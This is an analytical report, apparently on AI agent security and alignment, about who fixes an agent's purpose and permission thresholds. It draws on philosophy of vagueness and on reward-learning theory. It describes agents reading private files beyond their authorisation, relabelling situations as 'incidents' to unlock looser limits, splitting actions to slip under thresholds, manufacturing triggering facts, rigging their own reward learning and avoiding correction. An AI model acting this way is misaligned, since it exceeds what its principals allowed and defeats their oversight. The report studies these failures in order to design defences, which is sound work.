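# Fixing the operative context before an AI acts, and who is entitled to set it

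## Why the same action can be allowed for one purpose and forbidden for another

Whether an action is allowed often depends on its purpose. A nurse may open a patient's file to treat the patient but not out of curiosity, even though the access log looks the same in both cases. The same is true of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to read files, send emails or move money. Whether a particular call is acceptable depends on its *operative context*, meaning the purpose, circumstances and standards by which people judge whether an action is permissible. Older software seldom raised this issue because each program had one job, which its makers knew. A general-purpose agent gets a new job with every request and often has to work out what the job covers. If it has any influence over its own purpose, it can choose one that permits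 the action it was already likely to take. One proposed remedy is for somebody else to fix the purpose and limits beforehand, and to prevent the agent from revising them.

### Words whose edges move

Limits on agents tend to rely on words like "intrusive" or "excessive access". Philosophers call such words *vague predicates*. They clearly apply in some cases and clearly don't in others, but a small change never seems to affect whether they apply. If reading forty personal records is excessive for some task, reading thirty-nine surely is too, since one record could hardly matter. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that reading no records at all is excessive. This is the sorites paradox, and philosophers still disagree about which step to reject.

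The cut-off for words like "enough" and "bald" seems to move with the purpose at hand. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, gives the example of Smith measuring out coffee grounds. If Smith wants a cup to wake up with, one grain fewer cannot matter. If Smith has put twenty quarters on one pan of a finely calibrated balance and wants the grounds to tip it, one grain may well matter. Smith's purpose determines both how many grains are "enough" and whether "enough" has a sharp cut-off at all. In another of Graff's cases, a casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, turns an actor away as not bald. The next day the agent tells the same actor that he is bald and looks right for Mikhail Gorbachev. The actor's hair has not changed, and on both days "bald" means bald for a man.

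Graff argues that "expensive" means costing *significantly* more than some norm, and that whether a difference is significant depends on people's interests as well as on its size. A change in those interests can therefore change which things count as expensive, even if every price stays the same. If we apply this account to AI agents, "excessive access" would mean significantly more access than the task needs, and what counts as significant would depend on what the people concerned care about.

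Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both Graff's view and a related one on which the content of a vague word shifts with context. But he objects to using such accounts to dissolve the sorites paradox, and the casting example holds whether or not they dissolve it. One can also explain a moving cut-off without a theory of meaning, by holding that reading private records is equally intrusive whatever the reason, but that a serious purpose justifies more intrusion. Both explanations give somebody writing limits for an agent a graded quantity, such as intrusiveness, and a *permissibility threshold*, the point on that scale beyond which the action is forbidden in a given context.

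Speakers cannot put the cut-off for a word like "tall" anywhere they like. On Graff's account, no standard makes the sun green, every standard makes a clear afternoon sky blue, and if two men are visibly similar in height, either both count as tall or neither does. Speakers do have leeway between the clear cases. Someone describing two suspicious-looking men in an airport, both a little over five foot eleven, can often answer either "yes" or "no" when a friend asks whether they are tall. This leeway is harmless in conversation but becomes a problem when the answer also determines what the speaker may do next.

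### One tool call, two instructions

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the account is private or for work, and whether the user wanted to clear out junk or erase something sensitive. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a money transfer, which is right when the user has asked for a refund to the person who paid her last week, but is theft when she has asked for a summary of her inbox. A rule that ignores purpose must either permit transfers, which leaves the inbox task open to theft, or forbid them, which prevents the refund.

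Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a restrictive and a permissive blanket rule on twenty office tasks they had devised. When the agent was forbidden to change anything, it finished none of the tasks, because each involved writing something. When it was allowed to do anything except delete, it finished 12.2 on average, but the rule did not stop inappropriate actions. For example, they had planted an email in which an employee asked the recipient to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Forwarding them is reasonable if the user has told the agent to do what urgent emails ask, but unreasonable if the user only wants the inbox sorted. With limits written separately for each task, the agent finished 12.0 tasks on average, and the limits blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked for that kind of action. The authors call these results preliminary, and twenty synthetic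 tasks are too few to give reliable numbers, but the problem with blanket rules is clear without them.

People also judge the same action differently when its purpose changes, though they disagree about when it is allowed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature. In one pair, an agent proposes the same calendar edit twice, once after the instruction "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" and once after a request only to look for conflicts and report them. Across twelve such pairs, the rate at which ten language models chose to act fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer asked for the action. Three human annotators' votes for acting also fell, but only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the twelve cases with the narrower instruction, most of them still thought the agent should go ahead. The annotators were all computer-science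 students and don't represent people in general. Still, if three people with similar training disagree over a calendar edit, applying a rule against "exceeding the task" will require judgment.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity when they checked the scoring in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. A performer had asked an AI agent to send some show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator thought this went beyond the instruction, while the AI model that scored the runs classed the additions as harmless context. They disagreed about how much the phrase "show date information" covers, not about what had been sent.

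### The missing sales figures

An invented example shows how an agent could exploit this. A company uses an agent to compile its quarterly sales report, but some of the figures are missing. The agent is technically able to open another team's private records, where the figures probably are. The company rates the intrusiveness of that act at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It allows acts rated up to 0.3 for routine reporting and up to 0.8 for incident response, when something has gone wrong and people need to find out what.

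Reading the records is forbidden as routine reporting, because 0.6 exceeds 0.3, but allowed by a wide margin as incident response. The records, the other team and the act of reading are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether missing figures count as an "incident", which is a vague word. Missing data is an irregularity and some irregularities are incidents, so a fluent language model can easily write a justification for calling missing data an incident.

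*Context shopping* is choosing or redescribing the context because doing so makes a desired action permissible. An agent that may pick its context freely can ignore the limit of the context it is in and find one with a higher limit. Its effective limit is therefore the highest available, here max(0.3, 0.8) = 0.8, and the company's limit of 0.3 no longer constrains it. In practice a description must be somewhat plausible (a complete and tidy spreadsheet could not be described as an emergency), so the agent gets the highest limit among the plausible descriptions. Vaguer terms make more descriptions plausible.

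Something close to the first half of this story has happened in testing. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks in a simulated environment that left the unauthorised route technically open, and ran four models through them under various settings. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user wanted the agent to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there. The model overreached to find a missing number, but nothing in Zhang and colleagues' description suggests that it renamed its purpose to justify the step, so this is not yet a case of context shopping.

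In one type of pressure that Zhang and colleagues tested, someone without authority presents an out-of-scope action as reasonable, urgent or caring, which amounts to offering the agent a more permissive description of its situation. In another, the instruction names an outcome but does not specify its extent. Their headline comparison does not report these two types separately. On matched tasks, ordinary pressures, which involve no attacker, together led to overreach in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions planted in the material.

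When data would help with a task, it is easier to argue that permission to use it must have been intended. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls acts such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget "data overreach". The bank data would help with the budget, just as the private records would complete the sales report, but neither fact amounts to permission.

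### Shopping and honest correction

A change of description can also be proper. Suppose the agent finds evidence that an intruder deleted the sales figures overnight. "Routine reporting" was then a mistaken description, and calling the situation an incident corrects it. The agent might use the same words in the dishonest case, but there it changes the description to get the permission that comes with the new label, rather than because of evidence about the situation.

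We can ask whether the agent would still call the gap an incident if incident response carried a limit of 0.1. This helps to distinguish an agent that is honestly correcting a label from one that is shopping for a favorable label. An honest corrector would still use the word, because the intruder is just as real when the label is inconvenient. An agent that dropped the word once it stopped being useful was shopping. The answer is hard to determine because observers mostly see what an agent writes and does, its reasons may be mixed, and a shopper can choose a true description by luck. The accuracy of the new label therefore doesn't settle whether the agent was correcting or shopping, although it obviously bears on what should happen next.

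The agent's use of the new description is easier to observe. An agent honestly correcting a description can ask someone else to confirm it and lose little except time, whereas an agent shopping for a label gains nothing until it acts on it. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the others. The user in these runs was a language model following a near-fixed script, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap does not prove that asking causes restraint.

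### Taking the choice away

In the strongest form of the remedy, a *principal* (a party on whose behalf or under whose instructions the system acts) sets both the purpose and the threshold before the agent starts, and the agent can change neither. For example, on Monday the company sets the purpose to "routine reporting" and the threshold to 0.3. On Tuesday the agent discovers that figures are missing. Reading the other team's records scores 0.6, which is over the limit however the agent describes the gap. The agent may still report the gap, ask for the figures, or suggest that the company is dealing with an incident, but it may not act on that suggestion itself.

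Because the principal sets the limit on intrusion early, it does not yet know which records the agent will want to open and has less opportunity to tailor the limit to them. If the principal fixed the purpose but not the limit, the agent would have to judge how much intrusion a sales report justifies. If the agent could reinterpret the limit, the company would again be relying on the agent's judgment.

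There is some evidence that stating limits in advance helps. In the system of Tiffany and colleagues, a separate language model derives a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else. Material the agent reads later can be used in the checks but cannot change their criteria. Pochampally found that three models given explicit written policies followed them almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%, although models' decisions were far less steady where the delegation was ambiguous. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, reports a test in which deleting the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%.

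*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats such declarations as a nuisance in benchmark design, because an agent can match the declaration's text instead of working out the boundaries of the task. The remedy only requires the agent to match a declared limit, so this behavior suits it fairly well, provided the declaration covers the case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, adds that boundaries should stay in place when the agent changes its plan, a requirement that closely fits the sales example.

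Several parties could fix the context. The *developer* trains the model and sets its outermost limits, the *operator* deploys it in a product or workflow, and the *user* gives it tasks. AI companies draw much the same distinctions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users as principals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command of OpenAI, developers and users, where "developers" means what this report calls operators. In the sales example, the developer is the laboratory that trained the model, the operator is the company, and the user might be an analyst in the sales department. Whichever of them fixes the context in a given case is the *setter*. The other team is an *affected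 party* because the action affects its interests, but it gives the agent no instructions and may not know that the agent exists.

These parties would not all draw the line in the same place. Graff says of her own theory that "exactly whose interests are at issue is a delicate question", and then largely sets the question aside, as a theorist of vagueness can. But the analyst wants a complete report and the other team wants its records left alone, so a company installing the agent has to decide who may set the context and whether the other team gets a say.

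How the company enforces the setting is a separate matter. A line in the agent's instructions is weaker than a check outside the agent that blocks the call, and even an outside check depends on the quality of what the setter wrote. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request to their system produces a broad policy, which may let harmful calls through.

A limit set in advance can also get in the way when something unforeseen happens. If an intruder really did delete the figures, a limit chosen on Monday for routine reporting will delay an investigation on Tuesday that everyone at the company wants, possibly including the team whose records are at stake. The setter may even find that the company's definition of "incident", however careful, doesn't settle the case, a possibility that philosophers call open texture.

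Another question is what stops the person who sets the purpose from choosing one just because it permits the action they want. A manager who is curious about the other team's records can declare an incident on Monday morning, before the agent starts. The agent then reads the records, because a principal has chosen the purpose and the threshold in advance and the agent cannot change either.

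## What exactly has to be fixed

The company's policy for its sales agent has a simple form. Write *s*(*a*) for the intrusiveness score of an action *a*, and θ(*c*) for the permissibility threshold in a context *c*. The rule is then:

*c* permits *a* if and only if *s*(*a*) ≤ θ(*c*)

Opening the private records, at 0.6, passes under incident response (0.8) but not under routine reporting (0.3).

For an agent that may choose *c* from a set *C* of contexts, the rule shrinks to:

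*s*(*a*) ≤ max θ(*c*), taken over every *c* in *C*

Writing more policies does not lower this limit. If the company adds a context for payroll work with a threshold of 0.1, the maximum is still 0.8, and a context with a threshold above 0.8 would raise it. The company could instead require an action to pass in *every* context that plausibly fits the situation, so that the lowest threshold sets the limit. The agent would then gain nothing by finding new descriptions. But the limit would stay at 0.3 during a real break-in as long as "routine reporting" remained a plausible description of the agent's work.

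The rule uses one score, but an action can be costly or irreversible as well as intrusive, so a company might need several scores, each with its own threshold. The score may also depend on the context, in which case the agent would look for the context with the largest margin θ(*c*) − *s*(*a*, *c*). It could then gain from a context that lowers the action's score as well as from one that raises the threshold.

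### Four parts of the rule

Fixing the purpose settles *c*, and fixing the threshold settles θ(*c*). Somebody must also set the score for opening the records at 0.6 rather than 0.2, and decide whether missing figures count as an incident. Finally, an *amendment rule* must specify who may change a fixed context, when, and by what procedure.

| What to fix | A setting for the sales agent | What the agent can do if this stays open |
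|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Routine reporting | Work under incident response instead |
| Threshold | 0.3 | Decide that a sales report justifies 0.7 |
| Scoring and classification | Opening private records scores 0.6; missing figures alone are not an incident | Score the records at 0.2, or call the gap an incident |
| Amendment rule | Only the head of security may declare an incident, after checking the logs | Declare one itself, or find a colleague who will |

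If a company tells its agent to treat its work as routine reporting whatever happens, nobody has to classify the context, although somebody still has to score each action. But a company that wants its agent to be useful in an emergency will probably write a conditional instruction, such as "routine reporting, unless there is an incident". Even if the company fixes the purposes and thresholds for both cases, somebody must still decide which case applies.

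### Misclassifying the case, or changing it

An agent that cannot change the purpose or the threshold can still misclassify the case. It can call the missing figures an incident, or describe the private records as shared files and give them a low score. It can also split the action into smaller ones. If opening one record scores 0.02, each of thirty openings is under a limit of 0.3, though together they score 0.6. The company can prevent this use of the sorites paradox only by scoring the total.

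*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for agents that maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent might tamper with the program that calculates its reward, or it might corrupt the information that goes into the program. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The standard for success is unchanged, but the car now meets it using false information.

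One possible solution is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, so that a car that knows its GPS is wrong earns nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs accurately. The company would have to judge the sales agent's case by what the agent believes about the missing figures, not by what it writes about them. That same difficulty made shopping hard to tell from honest correction.

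*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models misclassification in a different setting. A regulator infers an agent's profile from its past behaviour and offers a matching incentive, and the agent can imitate another profile to make a better offer more likely. In that model, the agent loses something by imitating. A language model loses almost nothing by writing "incident" in place of "gap", so the company cannot rely on such a loss to discourage it.

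The other route is to bring about the facts that trigger a looser context. Suppose the agent runs a faulty import that destroys the sales figures. Even a perfectly accurate classifier will then classify this as an incident, because it is one. The forum post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot rewarded for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they have the right to enter, which the bot checks by asking for a password. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that the algorithm in such an arrangement has an incentive to give the user the password while nominally asking for it. The user then knows the password, so the check works correctly.

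An independent classifier therefore helps against false descriptions but not against manufactured facts. To deal with manufactured facts, the company needs to know whether the agent's actions can affect which context applies.

### When an agent can steer its own goal

Armstrong and colleagues study that question for goals. Their agent starts without knowing its goal and has to learn it while acting. The goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every complete history of actions and observations. A *learning process* ρ gives the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) that *R* is the right reward function given a complete history *h*. The agent maximises the reward it expects under whichever function it ends up with, so it has a reason to end up with one that is easy to satisfy.

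The agent also has a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each environment μ, meaning each way the world might respond to the agent's actions. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The definitions follow.

- A process is *unriggable* if the expected value of *e*(*h*) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards. In symbols, Σ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π, ξ) *e*(*h*), summed over complete histories, does not depend on the policy π for any history so far *h*ₘ.
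- A process is *riggable* if this sum does depend on the policy. The agent can then push its expected goal in a direction it prefers.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment. There must be a distribution η over reward functions for each environment such that P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*, ξ), summed over environments. The agent's history enters the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment it is in.

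Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent that is only collecting evidence about a fact cannot, on average, move its own opinion in a chosen direction. Everitt and colleagues, however, use "uninfluenceable" for processes whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable".

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

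| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals what both think. If the child knows that they disagree and who thinks what, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother.

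When all four combinations are equally likely, the child expects 5.5 from either parent and has no reason to prefer one. But in one combination the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child would become certain of banking by asking her or of medicine by asking him. If the right career were a fact about that world, only one of those conclusions could be right. The choice of parent must therefore be deciding the career, even though the child doesn't know which way.

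Riggable processes can also make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother now loses the child 1 point, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. But the lost point makes asking her the worse choice for either a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions leads the best policy to make this kind of sacrifice with certainty.

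A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more disturbing version. An agent can ask a human to try heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it sees the human's look of ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the human refuses, and the agent learns a function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the agent gives the drug because it expects 5 from giving it and only 1 from asking. The commenter finds it odd that the agent knows beforehand how its own action will change its view, which is a fair description of what is wrong with a riggable process. The sales agent would be doing something similar if it opened the records first and relied on the manager being pleased with the finished report.

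### Why unriggable is not enough

An agent can manipulate a process that it cannot rig. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess and a coin decides its side. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap the rewards, though not the sides. Swapping reverses the agent's goal in every game, but the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because it then gets its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

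A process can stop being unriggable when the agent learns something. The career example is unriggable only if the child thinks the two ways its parents could disagree are equally likely. The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* considers a child (there a robot) that finds a parent's diary. If the diary shows that the mother favours banking, asking her now leads to banking for certain, while the father is still equally likely to give either answer. The child can expect 10 from asking its mother and 5.5 from asking its father, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on a career beforehand, the child would have learned both answers from the diary and would have had no way to steer the outcome.

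Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history. The follow-up post illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. A child who can ask only one question sees the same odds in this story as in the one where all four combinations are equally likely, but the career now depends on the ghost's decision, which the child cannot change.

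The converse protects less than it seems to, because equivalent processes lead to the same best behaviour. Suppose, in the chess game, that the agent's goal, a win for white or for black, is fixed in advance, and that its choice before the toss changes which side it plays. All the probabilities and rewards match the original game. The process is now uninfluenceable, because the agent can't control its goal. But the agent still makes the swap, changing its side instead of its goal, and still gets its reward by losing the game.

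In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, one reader raises a related objection. If a reward function counts how much the human teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can change that function, the agent cannot rig the goal but has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. A fixed operative context has the same gap, because the agent cannot change the standard but can still change the facts that the standard refers to.

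### What would have happened without the agent

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with the example of a reward written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can find out what the reward was but can't change it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. But if it refers to what *would* have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a new message, because that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

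In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function in each environment as the one the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent may follow a different policy, but this does not change which reward function the default would have led to.

They tested the idea in a small simulated grid. Money lies north of the agent and a stethoscope lies south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent collects anything without asking a parent, the process assigns equal probability to both careers. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. Both agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 training runs for each setup.

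| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then collects the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 by the mother's answer | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 by the mother's answer | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
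| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

When the mother favours banking and the father medicine, the standard agent wastes time asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal is settled only when it is told the answer. When both parents favour medicine, it does not ask. An answer would commit it to the stethoscope and a reward of 1, but if it doesn't ask, it can count half of the 10 points for the money. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can change its expected goal by not asking.

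These results clearly demonstrate the failures, but they are not evidence that the counterfactual agent finds the better career, because Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother's answer was correct and built the agent to follow it. The grid is also small, with twelve squares, and a real system would have to predict what people would have said in a situation that never occurred.

### From careers to contexts

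Armstrong and colleagues write about reward functions, not permissions, but their result suggests that the sales agent engages in a form of context shopping when it chooses which principal to ask. Suppose either the manager or the head of the records team may classify the missing figures, and the agent must accept the first answer. The manager would say "incident" and the head of the records team would say "routine". Both could be honest, because "incident" is vague enough to allow either answer. An agent that knows their views sets its own limit at 0.8 or 0.3 by choosing whom to email.

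If the agent has no idea what either person would say, it cannot shop for an answer in this way, but the protection is fragile. The agent's job involves reading email, and one message in which the manager complains about the missing figures would give it the same clue as the diary. It would be safer for the company to name one person to answer, or to have the two agree on a definition before the agent starts.

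The company also has to fix the limit that applies while a question is open. Suppose it sets a provisional limit of 0.65 until somebody classifies the case. Opening the records scores 0.6, which is under that limit, so an agent that expects to hear "routine" does better by staying silent, like the agent that refused to ask. If the strict limit of 0.3 applies until an answer arrives, the agent gains nothing by not asking.

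*Learning and manipulating learning* gives a less obvious example. An AI meets two guards, one of whom always lies, and wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. Asking a guard at random and acting on the answer is a proper learning process, although it may not learn what the designers wanted. The process is no longer proper if the AI carefully works out which guard is honest and commits to that guard's answer only once it is certain. An AI that is almost sure the honest guard will say "cake", but finds "death" easier to deliver, can stop just short of certainty or try to take control of the guard. Likewise, an instruction to keep investigating until it is clear whether there has been an incident lets the sales agent influence when that becomes clear.

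The counterfactual remedy also works fairly well for manufactured facts. Under it, the context is the one that would have applied if the agent had done nothing. If an intruder deletes the figures, there is an incident whether or not the agent acts, so the looser limit applies. If the agent deletes them, there would have been no incident without it, so the limit stays at 0.3. But the limit also stays at 0.3 when the agent deletes the figures by accident and the company urgently needs its help to recover them. Everitt and colleagues note a similar drawback in their own setting, where a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user would not have made that correction under the default policy.

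The analogy is weak in several places. The agent in the theory always prefers the reward function that yields the most reward, but a looser limit benefits the sales agent only if the stricter one forbids something it would otherwise do. The theory also assumes that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and maximises expected reward. A language model may do neither, and may pick the convenient description out of habit or error. The theory is therefore better at showing which arrangements an agent could exploit than at predicting how often it will.

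Averages also mean less for permissions than for rewards. An agent that maximises expected reward can treat an even mixture of two reward functions as a single function. If a limit is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, the average is 0.55, but no context in the example has that limit, and the action either passes or fails. In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guesses that uninfluenceability resembles having no effect on any individual case, while unriggability resembles having no effect on average. If that is right, a company should aim for uninfluenceability, the stronger property, because knowing that the agent's choice of principal makes no difference on average is little help to someone in the other team whose records it opened.

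### Changing a context that the agent cannot change

Principals will sometimes need to correct a context, and any way of correcting it gives the agent something to influence. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Avoiding this requires working out a great deal rigorously in advance. They leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and modify.

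An agent might also resist a correction. Everitt and colleagues analyse a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. The agent can also alter the program by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would alter the program to reward both objects, then collect both. A second agent judges the future by its present reward program and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. A third also uses its present program but plans as if the program will not change. It would neither tamper with the program nor avoid the user, and would end up collecting diamonds.

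These results are derivations about ideal agents under stated assumptions, not observations of trained ones. They still matter for the remedy, because an agent that cannot revise its own context might still prevent everyone else from revising it. The amendment rule has to exclude both. The sales agent should neither invent evidence of a break-in to leave routine reporting nor hide such evidence to stay in it.

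Another way to build an uninfluenceable process is to have the agent treat the user's intended goal as an unknown fact and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Under the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues, such an agent would have an incentive to seek more informative evidence, which is usually welcome but could extend to interrogating the user by force. This approach also depends on the designer's account of how people's statements relate to what they want. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the premise that a system's actions can shape what people want, and proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. These limits could in principle cover attempts to talk a manager into declaring an incident.

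A usable amendment rule for the sales agent might allow only the head of security to declare an incident, require her to first check logs that the agent cannot edit, and keep the limit at 0.3 until she decides. The agent may send her evidence but may not look for somebody else to ask. This reduces the agent's influence over the decision, but it can still affect her judgment by choosing what to report. The company also has to define what counts as an incident and as a declaration. Armstrong and colleagues face the same problem with the child. If the process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

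## Who sets the context in ordinary language

Anyone can announce a definition, but other people may go on using the word as they did before. Philosophers of language have several accounts of how speakers come to share a standard for a vague word, and what happens when they don't. A small domestic dispute shows how these accounts differ.

Ana and Ben share a flat and have a house rule that the living room must be clean before visitors arrive. On Saturday a nurse is coming at five to change the dressing on Ana's surgical wound, and Ben's friends are coming at eight for a party. Ben has tidied and vacuumed, but there is dust on the table and nobody has disinfected it. Ben says the room is clean and Ana says it isn't. They agree about the condition of the room, but he is thinking of the party and she is thinking of the nurse. The cut-off for "clean", like the cut-off for "bald", depends on the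 purpose. Can either of them decide which purpose counts?

### Keeping score

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game. For Lewis, the score of a baseball game at any stage includes the inning, strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs. The score determines which moves are correct, and the moves change the score. A conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers take for granted, how precise they expect each other to be, and which actions count as permissible.

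A baseball batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking there doesn't turn three balls into four. The score in a conversation, by contrast, tends to shift so that whatever somebody has just said becomes acceptable. Lewis calls this *accommodation*. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who didn't know Fred had children, they start taking it for granted that he does, provided nobody objects.

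Standards of precision work the same way. "France is hexagonal" is true on some reasonable ways of making "hexagonal" precise and false on others. Speakers treat such a sentence as true if it is true on enough of them, and how many are enough depends on the conversation. If someone says "Italy is boot-shaped" and no one objects, the standards fall as far as they need to, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable too. If someone instead denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences, the standards rise and "France is hexagonal" is no longer acceptable.

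So if Ana had said nothing, Ben's remark would have set a party standard. But she objected, and her denial requires a stricter standard, which would take effect if Ben did not object in turn.

Lewis would expect Ana to have the advantage, because standards rise more easily than they fall. A statement that depends on a looser standard can seem slightly wrong even when nobody objects to that standard, whereas raising the standard seems commendable even when it hinders the speakers' purpose. Lewis doesn't explain this asymmetry, but he shows how the philosopher Peter Unger exploited it to argue that hardly anything is flat. You say the pavement is flat, and Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter. Nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, so the pavement isn't flat, and Unger can presumably find something flatter than the desk. Ana could ask Ben whether the kitchen worktop is cleaner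 than the living-room table. If "clean" works like "flat" and he says yes, he must concede that the table isn't clean. The nurse could then use a sterile tray to make the same argument about Ana's worktop.

Lewis replies that Unger has changed the score. "The pavement is flat" was true enough in its original context, and Unger has not shown that his new context is more legitimate. Lewis makes the same point about a sceptic who stops someone from claiming certainty by saying "You might be the victim of a deceiving demon". The sceptic gets the last word only because speakers find it hard to lower the standard again, and a change can be hard to reverse without being an improvement. If Ben gives in to Ana, that tells us something about how conversations go, but it doesn't establish how clean a room has to be for a nurse.

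### When one person's word is enough

Lewis describes a case in which one speaker can move the boundary of what is permissible simply by speaking. Two people, whom he calls the master and the slave, are both willing for the master to control the slave. When the master says that something is impermissible, the boundary moves inward to make his statement true, and when he says that something is permissible, it moves outward. The slave's opinion about the boundary doesn't matter.

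This power holds only within certain limits and depends on both people being willing. Lewis lists coercion among the possible reasons for their willingness, so this condition does not make the arrangement fair. The master can also leave it unclear what is allowed, for example by saying that some of a group of forbidden actions are now permitted without saying which. Perhaps the ones that were closest to being permissible become so, but then the two of them need a ranking of how close each action was and rules for changing that ranking.

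Lewis also discusses naming a ship. Someone who says "I hereby name this ship the *Generalissimo Stalin*" makes the statement true by saying it, but only in the right circumstances. A passer-by who smashes a bottle on the hull and says the same words has not named the ship. Lewis treats wedding vows the same way, and concludes that the use of language blends into other social practices. In these cases, the speaker's power to change the score comes from something outside the sentence, such as an office, a ceremony or a relationship of control. Ana has no such position over Ben. If their lease made her the judge of when the room is clean, her saying "it isn't" would settle the matter under the lease.

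What counts as the score is less clear when nobody has this kind of power. In baseball, one could say the score is whatever the rules imply, or whatever some scoreboard shows, whether that is the lit board, the one in the umpire's head, or the ones in many people's heads so far as they agree. For conversation, Lewis settles on the participants' mental scoreboards, but Ana's and Ben's differ.

### A record kept jointly

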